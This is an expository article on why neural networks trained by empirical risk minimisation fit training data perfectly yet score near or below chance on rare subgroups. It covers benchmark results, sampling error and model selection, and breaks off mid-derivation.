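# Perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy on rare subgroups under empirical risk minimisation

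## Empirical risk minimisation, subgroups and chance accuracy

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning classifier. It adjusts the model to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Large neural networks trained this way often label every training example correctly. Such a network can do well on most new data and still fail on rare kinds of example, sometimes doing no better than random guessing on kinds it labelled perfectly in training. Researchers have offered four main explanations. The model may rely on a misleading cue because this leaves fewer examples to memorise individually. Training may stop before the model learns a harder but more reliable feature. There may be too few examples of the rare kinds. Or the network may compute good features but weight them badly in its last layer. More than one explanation can hold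 at once, and which ones apply depends on the data and the model.

### Average loss and groups

Suppose the training set holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ gives each example a number, high when the model with parameters $\theta$ gets it badly wrong and near zero when the model gets it right with confidence. ERM chooses

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

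Empirical risk minimisation uses the average error on the training sample as a proxy for the error over the whole population of possible examples, which nobody can compute directly. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that, with enough data, the two errors are close if training and new examples come independently from the same distribution and the model is of a suitably limited kind. Modern networks are so flexible that these classical guarantees become vacuous, but the networks often predict well anyway.

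The formula also gives every example the same weight. This matters in a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

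A group is a pair $g = (y, a)$ of a label and an attribute, here the type of bird and the type of background, so the photographs fall into four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. A model that misclassified only these 56 would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%.

Accuracy therefore needs measuring group by group. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ for the share of group $g$ that the model labels correctly and $p_g$ for the group's share of the data. Then

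$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

Worst-group accuracy is the most common measure of robustness to misleading cues, according to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024). Some researchers also report the plain mean of the group accuracies, which gives a group of 56 examples the same weight as a group of thousands. For example, suppose a bird classifier is always right when bird and background match and right half the time when they do not. If the minority groups make up 5% of the data, its average accuracy is 97.5%, its mean over groups is 75%, and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. The bird test set splits each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the group results by the training proportions when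 they report an average.

The generalisation gap of a group is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy:

$$\mathrm{gap}_g = \mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{train}} - \mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{test}}.$$

(Sagawa and colleagues define the gap using loss, as test loss minus training loss.) If a model classifies every training example correctly, called a perfect fit or interpolation, its training accuracy is 100% for every group. Any difference in test accuracy between groups then comes entirely from their different gaps. The model has not misclassified training examples from the rare group to fit the common ones better, as a less flexible model might.

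### Core features and shortcuts

The bird's body is the core feature in these photographs because its shape and plumage determine the label in all four groups. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature. It matches the label in 95% of the training photographs but suggests the wrong label in the minority groups. The terms "core" and "spurious" follow Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Other names for much the same failure include simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name seldom cite those who use another.

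An ordinary test set does little to expose a shortcut. If new photographs mix birds and backgrounds in the same proportions as the training set, a rule that uses only the background scores 95%. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, and test pictures built the same way cannot show which rule it uses. It had learned to use position, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the shapes.

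### Many perfect fits

An overparameterised model has enough capacity to fit its training data perfectly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with random ones. Several standard networks still reached 99–100% training accuracy. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so the networks could only fit them by memorising the label of each training example.

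A model with this much capacity can fit the bird photographs perfectly in many ways. It could classify by the bird and memorise any photographs in which the bird is hard to make out. It could also classify by the background and memorise the photographs, a few hundred at most, in which the bird and background don't match. Both solutions have zero training error, but only the first would correctly classify a new photograph of a waterbird in a forest.

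Zero training error alone guarantees nothing about performance on new data. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) proves this by constructing model classes, including neural networks, in which every training set has at least two perfect fits. One converges to the best possible predictor as data accumulate, for essentially any source of data, while the other fails to learn "in the worst possible sense". A simple and efficient algorithm can find either.

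As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the ERM rule does not specify how to break ties among models with the same minimal error. In practice the training procedure breaks them, through the choice of architecture, starting weights, optimiser and stopping time. *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that every perfect fit matches the training set equally well, so the training set alone cannot explain why one generalises and another does not. The ambiguity also arises without a perfect fit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar error, and says this is a problem when those predictors behave differently once the data change.

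### Margin, and the fit that gradient descent prefers

Mathematicians know which perfect fit the usual training procedure finds for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score $w \cdot x$. A positive score means one label ($y = 1$) and a negative score means the other ($y = -1$). Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that when inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions of $w$ label the training data correctly, but only some of them generalise well.

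The margin of a perfect fit is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. The maximum-margin classifier is the perfect fit with the largest margin, the one that leaves the widest empty strip between the two classes. There is an equivalent definition in terms of the size of the weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

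The two agree because an example's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by $\|w\|$. When the nearest example's score has absolute value 1, its distance is $1/\|w\|$, so the smallest weights give the greatest distance.

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,(w \cdot x)})$, which never reaches zero. An example with a correct score of 1 has a loss of about 0.31. Multiplying all the weights by ten lowers the loss to about 0.00005 without changing any prediction. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it can keep enlarging them forever once it has separated the classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin direction. This holds for any data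 that a linear classifier can separate, from any starting point, if the step size is small enough. It requires no explicit preference for a large margin or small weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as picking out one solution "among infinitely many zero-training-error predictors".

Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The distance to it typically shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while the loss falls like $1/t$, so a real training run may stop well short of the limit. The preference for this direction is also specific to plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change it. Much less was known about deep networks when Vardi surveyed the subject in 2022. A weaker guarantee of the same type holds for networks whose outputs scale in a regular way with their weights,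 but it does not cover ResNets, the image networks used in many experiments on rare groups. The linear theorem applies most directly when the features are fixed and only a final linear layer is trained.

### Accuracy at chance and below it

Chance accuracy is the accuracy of random guessing. With $k$ equally common classes it is $1/k$, which is 50% for two classes, 33% for three, and 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels scored between 9.8% and 10.6% on the test images, as expected, because the random labels contained no information about the correct ones.

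Comparing accuracy with chance needs more care within a single group, because every member has the same label. Guessing by a fair coin flip still scores 50% on average. But a model that favours one label regardless of the image, perhaps because that label covers 90% of the training set, will score well below 50% on groups with the other label. The comparison with 50% is clearest when the two labels are equally common in training. Accuracy is also noisier in small groups. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-imaging researchers, cites work in which classifiers reached 70% on two-class problems whose labels carried no information, purely because the data sets were small.

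Accuracy near chance on a group suggests that the model learned nothing about the group that transfers to new members. Guessing would not get 98 answers in 100 wrong, so a model with accuracy that far below chance must be responding consistently to something in the input, but in the wrong direction for that group. In a two-class problem, reversing the model's answers would give an excellent classifier for the group.

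Delzer and Bender give a clear example in which the labels are equally common. Their synthetic images show a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the label, and the background's brightness also corresponds to the label in 98% of the training images. Of the 800 training images, only 8 were in each of the two minority groups. A network trained by ERM classified all 800 correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%. Its accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size was 51.1%. An average near 50% does not by itself show that a model is guessing, since this network was nearly perfect on the two majority groups and failed almost completely on the two minority ones.

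The same pattern occurs in language tasks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models used a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. The models were almost always right when this shortcut gives the correct answer, but mostly scored under 10% when it gives the wrong one, where chance accuracy is 50%. For example, the shortcut wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

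A model can score this low without fitting its training data perfectly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two classes from images whose colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time, then tested it on images whose colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% in testing. A rule based on colour alone would have scored about 85% and then 10%, so the network relied mostly, but not entirely, on colour.

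How to interpret a low test accuracy depends on whether the shortcut has become uninformative or reversed. When Geirhos and colleagues moved their stars and moons so that position no longer went with either shape, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, although the network was following a definite rule. In a minority group, the shortcut points to the wrong label, so relying on it alone gives an accuracy near zero. Scores in between are harder to interpret. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, one of Delzer and Bender's networks got 38.2% of its worst group right, or 63 of 165 images. Random guessing would score that low only about once in several hundred tries, so the network was probably following the shortcut on some images and hair colour on others. Such a mixture could also produce exactly 50%, so a score at chance only suggests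 that nothing transferred. Accuracy on the other group with the same label helps to interpret the score. If a model recognises nearly all waterbirds on water and half of those on land, the background is affecting its answers, and it has not failed to learn about waterbirds in general.

None of this is visible in the training accuracy. The network with 1.8% accuracy on its worst test group and the network with 38.2% had both scored 100% on every group in training. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks also reached 100% training accuracy both with random labels, where its test accuracy was 9.8%, and with the true labels, where it was between 86% and 89%. Training accuracy measures only whether each answer is right, not how the model arrived at it. Once a model has memorised the label of a particular photograph of a waterbird on land, it classifies that photograph correctly, regardless of how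 it would classify a new one.

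## How large the gap is on rare groups

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues measured the gap on the bird photographs and two other datasets. Their networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, but only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% of new examples from the worst group in each dataset.

### Three datasets from 2019

The smallest group in the bird dataset, Waterbirds, is the 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 images.

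Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because the people who wrote the contradictions often used one. Contradictions make up 76% of the training pairs with a negation word and 30% of those without. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

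Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, for the two image datasets and BERT, a language model, for MultiNLI. Both models were pretrained, so they had already learned general features of images or text. They kept the usual settings for regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and trained for 300 passes through the data on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only about three passes, but the longer training gave an equally high average test accuracy.

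| Dataset | Chance | Average accuracy, training | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 50% | 100% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The gap for the worst group is 40 points on Waterbirds, 59 on CelebA and 34 on MultiNLI. Some of this reflects the difficulty of the task, since a network that fits its training data perfectly usually does somewhat worse on new examples of any kind. The average gap, which gives an idea of how much, is 2.7 points on Waterbirds, 5.2 on CelebA and 17.4 on MultiNLI. So the worst group's gap is about fifteen times the average on Waterbirds, eleven times on CelebA and only twice on MultiNLI.

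Only the CelebA result is below chance, at 9 points under 50%. The sampling error for that group is a little under 4 points, so an unlucky choice of test images is unlikely to explain the result. The Waterbirds result is 10 points above 50%, with a sampling error of about 2 points. MultiNLI has three possible answers, so its 65.7% is nearly twice the chance rate. BERT clearly learned something about the worst MultiNLI group that carries over to new examples.

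A coin flip is also a somewhat high baseline for the image results. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and only 15% of the people in the CelebA training set are blond. Someone who guessed labels at random in these proportions would get 23% of waterbirds and 15% of blond people right. If the worst groups were waterbirds on land and blond men, the networks did much better than that. Some of the remaining errors on CelebA may be due to its labels, which Delzer and Bender note are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

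Sagawa and colleagues' main figures cover only the worst group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained the same kinds of network by ERM on the same data and published the test accuracy of every group. They chose their settings differently, so their worst-group figures are higher, but accuracy still differs widely between groups that have the same correct label and differ only in the shortcut. Their networks correctly classified 89.1% of blond women but 47.2% of blond men, and 96.3% of waterbirds on water but 72.6% of those on land.

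On MultiNLI, the worst group was pairs with a negation word in which the second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first, at 67.9%. The smallest group, pairs with a negation word in which the second sentence follows from the first, scored 80.4%. Contradictions without a negation word also scored below the smallest group, at 77.0%, despite having 57,498 training examples. Contradictions with a negation word scored 94.5% with only 11,158 training examples. A common group can therefore have low accuracy if it lacks the cue that usually goes with its label.

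### Why the average hides the failure

Each group lowers the average accuracy by its share of the data multiplied by its error rate. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a network with 60% accuracy on this group loses just under half a percentage point (1.2% × 40%) from its average. A network with 41.1% accuracy on blond men in CelebA loses about half a point.

Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3%, and their group accuracies show which groups the errors come from. The last column is each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the training set.

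| Group | Share of training set | Test accuracy | Points lost from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99.3% | 0.51 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 96.3% | 0.82 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 73.3% | 1.02 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.32 |

Errors on waterbirds on land, the worst group, lower average accuracy less than errors on any other group, even landbirds on land, where the network is almost always right. Raising accuracy on landbirds on land by a tenth of a percentage point would increase the average as much as raising accuracy on waterbirds on land by six points.

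The average also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence and reported an overall test accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 97.3% in the earlier work. The two networks are very similar, but Kumar counted every image in the balanced test set equally, whereas Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their training shares. Weighted that way, Kumar's group accuracies (99.7%, 93.6%, 77.8% and 57.3%, in the order of the table) average 97.0%.

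### Results with eight examples per rare group

Delzer and Bender's experiments, published in April 2026, are a harsher test. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, from random weights, so it had no features from earlier training. For four of their tasks, they built two versions of a dataset with 800 training and 200 validation images.

In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images in each class, which leaves two minority groups of 8 training images each. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the shortcut and the other is split 98% to 2%, so there is only one minority group, also with 8 training images. The shortcut is less useful in this version because one of its values is common in both classes.

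The tasks differ in what the network must recognise and in what it can use instead:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** whether a person is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- **CelebA Blond:** hair colour, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** whether a microscope image of tissue shows breast cancer that has spread, with the hospital of origin as the shortcut.
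- **Follicles:** whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, with its size as the shortcut.

Follicles is the exception to the 800-image design. Delzer and Bender used all 1,507 available images with their natural imbalance and trained on 80% of them. The smallest group in Follicles has 93 training images.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test | Mean over groups, test |
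|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 12.0% | 68.1% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 12.5% | 7.3% | 51.3% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 100% | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 100% | 38.2% | 72.7% |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 100% | 40.6% | 76.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100% | 9.2% | 55.3% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100% | 42.1% | 75.4% |
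| Follicles | 49.4% | 48.1% | 72.5% |

Seven of the nine networks fitted their training data perfectly, but all seven scored below 50% on their worst test group. Four of them scored 12% or less, which suggests that they relied on the shortcut rather than guessing.

The other two networks had not fitted all the training images in their worst groups. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, the network got only 1 of the 8 right, so its 7.3% on new images is hardly a failure to generalise. This may be because Delzer and Bender trained for up to 300 passes and kept the version with the highest overall validation accuracy, which could have come from before the network had fitted the rare images. The Follicles network had almost the same worst-group accuracy in training (49.4%) and testing (48.1%). On test accuracy alone, it looks much like the network for asymmetric Camelyon17, which had labelled every training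 image correctly.

The perfectly fitted networks did much worse here than on the 2019 datasets. Delzer and Bender used fewer rare examples, a stronger shortcut, a smaller network and no pretraining, all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. In their results, the lowest scores came from simple shortcuts such as brightness and a watermark. Scores were higher when the shortcut was gender, which a network has to infer from many features of a face.

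### Medical images

Camelyon17 shows how the same failure could affect a diagnosis. Tissue images from one of the two hospitals have a pink tint, while those from the other are more purple. Delzer and Bender selected images so that, in the symmetric version, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. They explain that such an imbalance could arise in practice if one hospital mainly screened healthy people while the other treated patients who already had breast cancer.

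The network classified all 800 training images correctly, including the 16 that broke the pattern, but only 9.2% of 1,700 new images from its worst group. On a test set with the same mix of patients as the training set, misclassifying every image from both rare groups would lower average accuracy by only two points. Delzer and Bender also describe a real network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

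In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including three large collections of chest X-rays. Networks trained by ERM scored 41.7% on the worst group of CheXpert, where the task is to say whether an X-ray shows any disease, and 50.1% on the worst group of CXRMultisite. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images in CheXpert and 574 of the 338,134 in CXRMultisite.

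Hundreds of rare examples were evidently too few to keep accuracy above chance when the rest of the dataset was this large. Without the matching training accuracies, these test accuracies do not show whether the networks fitted the rare patients but failed to generalise, as with Camelyon17, or never fitted them, as with Follicles. On a third collection, MIMIC-CXR, the task was the same as for CheXpert, but the smallest group made up 2.6% of the training data instead of 0.3%, and worst-group accuracy was 68.6%. The two collections also differ in other ways, so group size may not explain the difference in accuracy.

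On some of Yang and colleagues' other datasets, even a low score can be well above chance. ERM scored 27.7% on the worst group of Living17, for example, where there are 17 classes and chance is about 6%. Living17's test set also contains kinds of example that are missing from the training set altogether, which is a different problem from having only a few.

### Sampling error in small groups

Rare groups are often rare in the test set too, which makes their accuracy hard to measure. If a network's true accuracy on a group is $a$ and the test set contains $n$ independent examples from it, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

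$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The worst group in CelebA Blond has 165 test images. At an accuracy of 38.2%, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the true accuracy is plausibly between about 31% and 46%. The difference between the symmetric version (38.2%) and the asymmetric one (40.6%) is four images, which means very little. The Camelyon17 figure of 9.2% is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.7 points, because it is based on 1,700 test images.

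This formula accounts only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same network with a different random start or order of examples can also change the result. Yang and colleagues trained each selected configuration three times, and their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.7 points on CelebA over five runs. Delzer and Bender trained only one network for each dataset, so their variation between runs is unknown. That variation would have to be enormous to turn 1.8% into a good score, but it could easily matter for the results around 40%.

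Validation sets are a bigger problem. Researchers use a validation set, separate from the training and test data, to choose between versions of a model. In Delzer and Bender's small datasets, each minority group has just two validation images, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one network is right on 70% of a rare group and another on 40%. With two images, the better network will score higher only 56% of the time. The two will tie 31% of the time, and the worse network will score higher 12% of the time.

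The validation set for symmetric Camelyon17 had only two images from each minority group, so the network's validation accuracy on those groups was misleading. It labelled both images from one group correctly and both from the other incorrectly. On the much larger test set, its accuracy was 9.2% on the worst group and averaged 55.3% over the four groups. If its test accuracy was at least 95% on each of the two common groups, it was at most 22% on each minority group, including the one that scored 100% in validation.

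The standard Waterbirds benchmark avoids this difficulty artificially. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in both the validation and test sets. The validation set therefore contains well over a hundred waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They did this to compare methods reliably, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier in practice, where validation data is usually as skewed as the training data.

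### Stopping rules and tuning

The measured gap also depends on how the researchers choose the final model. They usually try several combinations of training length, regularisation strength and step size, and keep the one that does best on the validation set. "Best" can mean the highest average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or worst-class accuracy. Measuring worst-class accuracy requires only the labels, but measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to record the background or gender in every validation image.

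The table below lists worst-group test accuracies for ERM on the three 2019 datasets, including figures from *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025). All the researchers started from pretrained ResNet-50 networks for images and, where they tested text, pretrained BERT.

| Source | How they chose the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Trained to convergence, one run | 57.3% | – | – |
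| Sagawa and colleagues | Trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Small search, stopped at best worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Best worst-class accuracy | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Best worst-class accuracy | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Best worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
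| Idrissi and colleagues | Best worst-group accuracy, 50 combinations of settings | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |

For networks trained to convergence, Kumar's 57.3%, from August 2026, is within sampling error of the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found seven years earlier. Where researchers chose between models, the figures range from 63.7% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 79.7% on CelebA. On MultiNLI they differ by at most 2 points, so tuning barely improved ERM there.

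The choice of validation measure cannot explain all these differences, because the researchers also searched different ranges of settings. In Bayat and colleagues' comparison, ERM does better on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set (72.6%) than without them (66.4%), but worse on CelebA (47.2% with labels and 54.3% without). The figures with group labels exactly match those of Liu and colleagues on all three datasets in the table, so they probably come from those older experiments. If so, the two rows differ in research group as well as selection rule.

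Idrissi and colleagues give a cleaner comparison by applying different selection rules to the same set of trained models. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and recorded accuracy throughout training. When they chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, ERM averaged 73.5% on the worst group over four datasets. (The fourth, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not.) Choosing by average validation accuracy instead lowered this average by 15.6 points. Keeping the worst-group rule but allowing only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping lowered it by 9.4 points.

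Their 85.5% on Waterbirds is the best of 50 attempts, selected using labels for the rare groups, so someone who simply trains a network should not expect it. The best setting trained for about 257 of the 360 passes they allowed, so the result did not come from stopping especially early. But it did use batches of 4 images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used 128. Even among their five best settings for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%.

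Yang and colleagues also compared rules for selecting a model, across many training methods and six datasets. They measured each rule against choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set, which nobody could identify in practice. Selecting by overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower on average. The gap was 30.9 points on CheXpert and 1.9 on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training data. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points.

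One reason may be that the worst group often belongs to the rarer class. In CelebA, for instance, 85% of the training images show people who are not blond, so a network can reach a high average accuracy while missing many blond people of both sexes. Accuracy on the blond class will show this. That accuracy would be less helpful if a network did well on blond women and badly only on blond men, because the training set has about sixteen times as many blond women. Worst-class selection did lose 5.0 points on CelebA, the most of any of the six datasets.

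Liu and colleagues found that choosing models by average accuracy usually leads to weaker regularisation and longer training. They did not report this comparison for ERM itself, but on Waterbirds, choosing settings this way lowered the worst-group accuracy of three methods designed to help rare groups by 14 to 34 points. The usual way of choosing a model therefore favours the closely fitted networks that do worst on rare groups, and the average accuracy does not reveal the problem.

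Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group the model recognises, but not how often the model is right when it gives a particular label. That second quantity, called precision, can fall as worst-group accuracy rises. A hair-colour classifier could recognise more blond men by answering "blond" more readily, but more of its "blond" answers would then be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for their worst class. They consider this especially worrying in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm can also do harm.

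Tuning narrows the gap but does not close it. Idrissi and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy throughout training and found it consistently higher on the training data than on the test data for every method and dataset, however strongly they regularised. Some models reached 100% accuracy on the worst group in training. None of the seven methods they compared, including those that used group labels during training, averaged more than 80.5% on the worst test group across the four datasets.

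## First view: a shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise

A model can fit its training data perfectly by relying on either the core feature or the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues argued that training favours whichever fit leaves fewer examples to memorise. In Waterbirds, bird and background do not match in about 5% of the training photographs. On this argument, the model relies on the background if the features that describe the bird misclassify a larger share.

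Sagawa and colleagues developed the argument to explain why larger image models did worse on rare groups under reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss so that rare groups count as much as common ones. The argument also applies to ERM, because reweighting does not change which perfect fit a linear classifier converges to.

### A simulation with 3,000 points

They first tested the idea on artificial data. Each of 3,000 training points had a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. The two matched in 90% of the points and differed in the other 300, which formed the minority groups. The model's input for each point was 100 core numbers with mean $y$ and variance 100, and 100 shortcut numbers with mean $a$ and variance 1, but not $a$ itself.

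Averaging 100 independent numbers divides their variance by 100. The average of the core numbers is therefore $y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign gives the correct label 84% of the time. The average of the shortcut numbers is $a$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign almost always equals $a$. Predicting that the label equals $a$ is correct for 90% of the training points but for none of the minority.

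The model was a linear classifier on random features. Each feature is a weighted sum of the 200 inputs, with random weights and any negative sum replaced by zero. Adding features makes the model larger, and with enough of them it can fit any training set perfectly.

With reweighting, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit the training data. Large models fitted the data perfectly, but their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. They did very well on new majority points and badly on new minority points. The groups differed only in whether the attribute matched the label, so the large models must have been using the shortcut.

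Sagawa and colleagues then changed the data in three ways:

- **No shortcut:** they gave the shortcut numbers a mean of zero, so that they carried no information about $a$. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error.
- **Balanced groups:** they made the minority as large as the majority. Large models then beat every small one on the worst group.
- **A noisier shortcut:** they changed the shortcut's variance and kept the core's at 100. Size did harm only when the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature.

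All three results fit the argument. Without the shortcut, the model has no alternative to the core feature that requires less memorisation. With balanced groups, a model that uses the shortcut must still memorise half the data. With a noisy shortcut, it must memorise many majority points as well as the minority ones.

The result for plain ERM needs another explanation, because its worst-group error stayed above 48% at every model size, including sizes too small to memorise the minority. The likely reason is that the shortcut helps to predict the label on average. The rule with the lowest possible average error for this data combines both features, and it gets about 7% of all points wrong but 54% of minority points. A rule that uses only the core feature gets 16% of every group wrong, so minimising average error favours the combined rule at any model size. The ability to memorise makes a clear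 difference only after reweighting, which removes the shortcut's advantage by making the attribute uninformative in the weighted data.

### How a linear model can memorise

Random features are hard to analyse, so Sagawa and colleagues proved their result for a simpler model with a separate place for memorised examples. Each input has three parts:

$$x = [\,x_{\text{core}},\; x_{\text{spu}},\; x_{\text{noise}}\,].$$

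The core feature is a single number, the label $y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. The shortcut is also a single number, the attribute $a$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$. The third part is a list of $N$ random numbers unrelated to the label or the attribute, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/N$. Increasing $N$ gives the model more capacity to memorise.

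Dividing the variance by $N$ keeps the squared length of each noise vector near $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, however many numbers it contains. The dot product of two different noise vectors has mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sqrt{N}$. With a million noise features and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$, a vector's dot product with itself is about 1, and its dot product with any other is typically about 0.001 in magnitude. Different noise vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal, or at right angles to each other.

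Suppose a classifier gets the 17th training example wrong. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of that example's noise vector to the classifier's weights changes the example's score by about $\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and hardly changes any other score. The classifier can now label this example correctly without having learned anything about other examples, old or new. The noise weights of the maximum-margin classifier are always a sum of such corrections:

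$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i} \alpha^{(i)}\, x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)}.$$

The size of $\alpha^{(i)}$ therefore shows how heavily the classifier relies on noise to label example $i$. By definition, the classifier memorises the example if

$$\left|\alpha^{(i)}\right| \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

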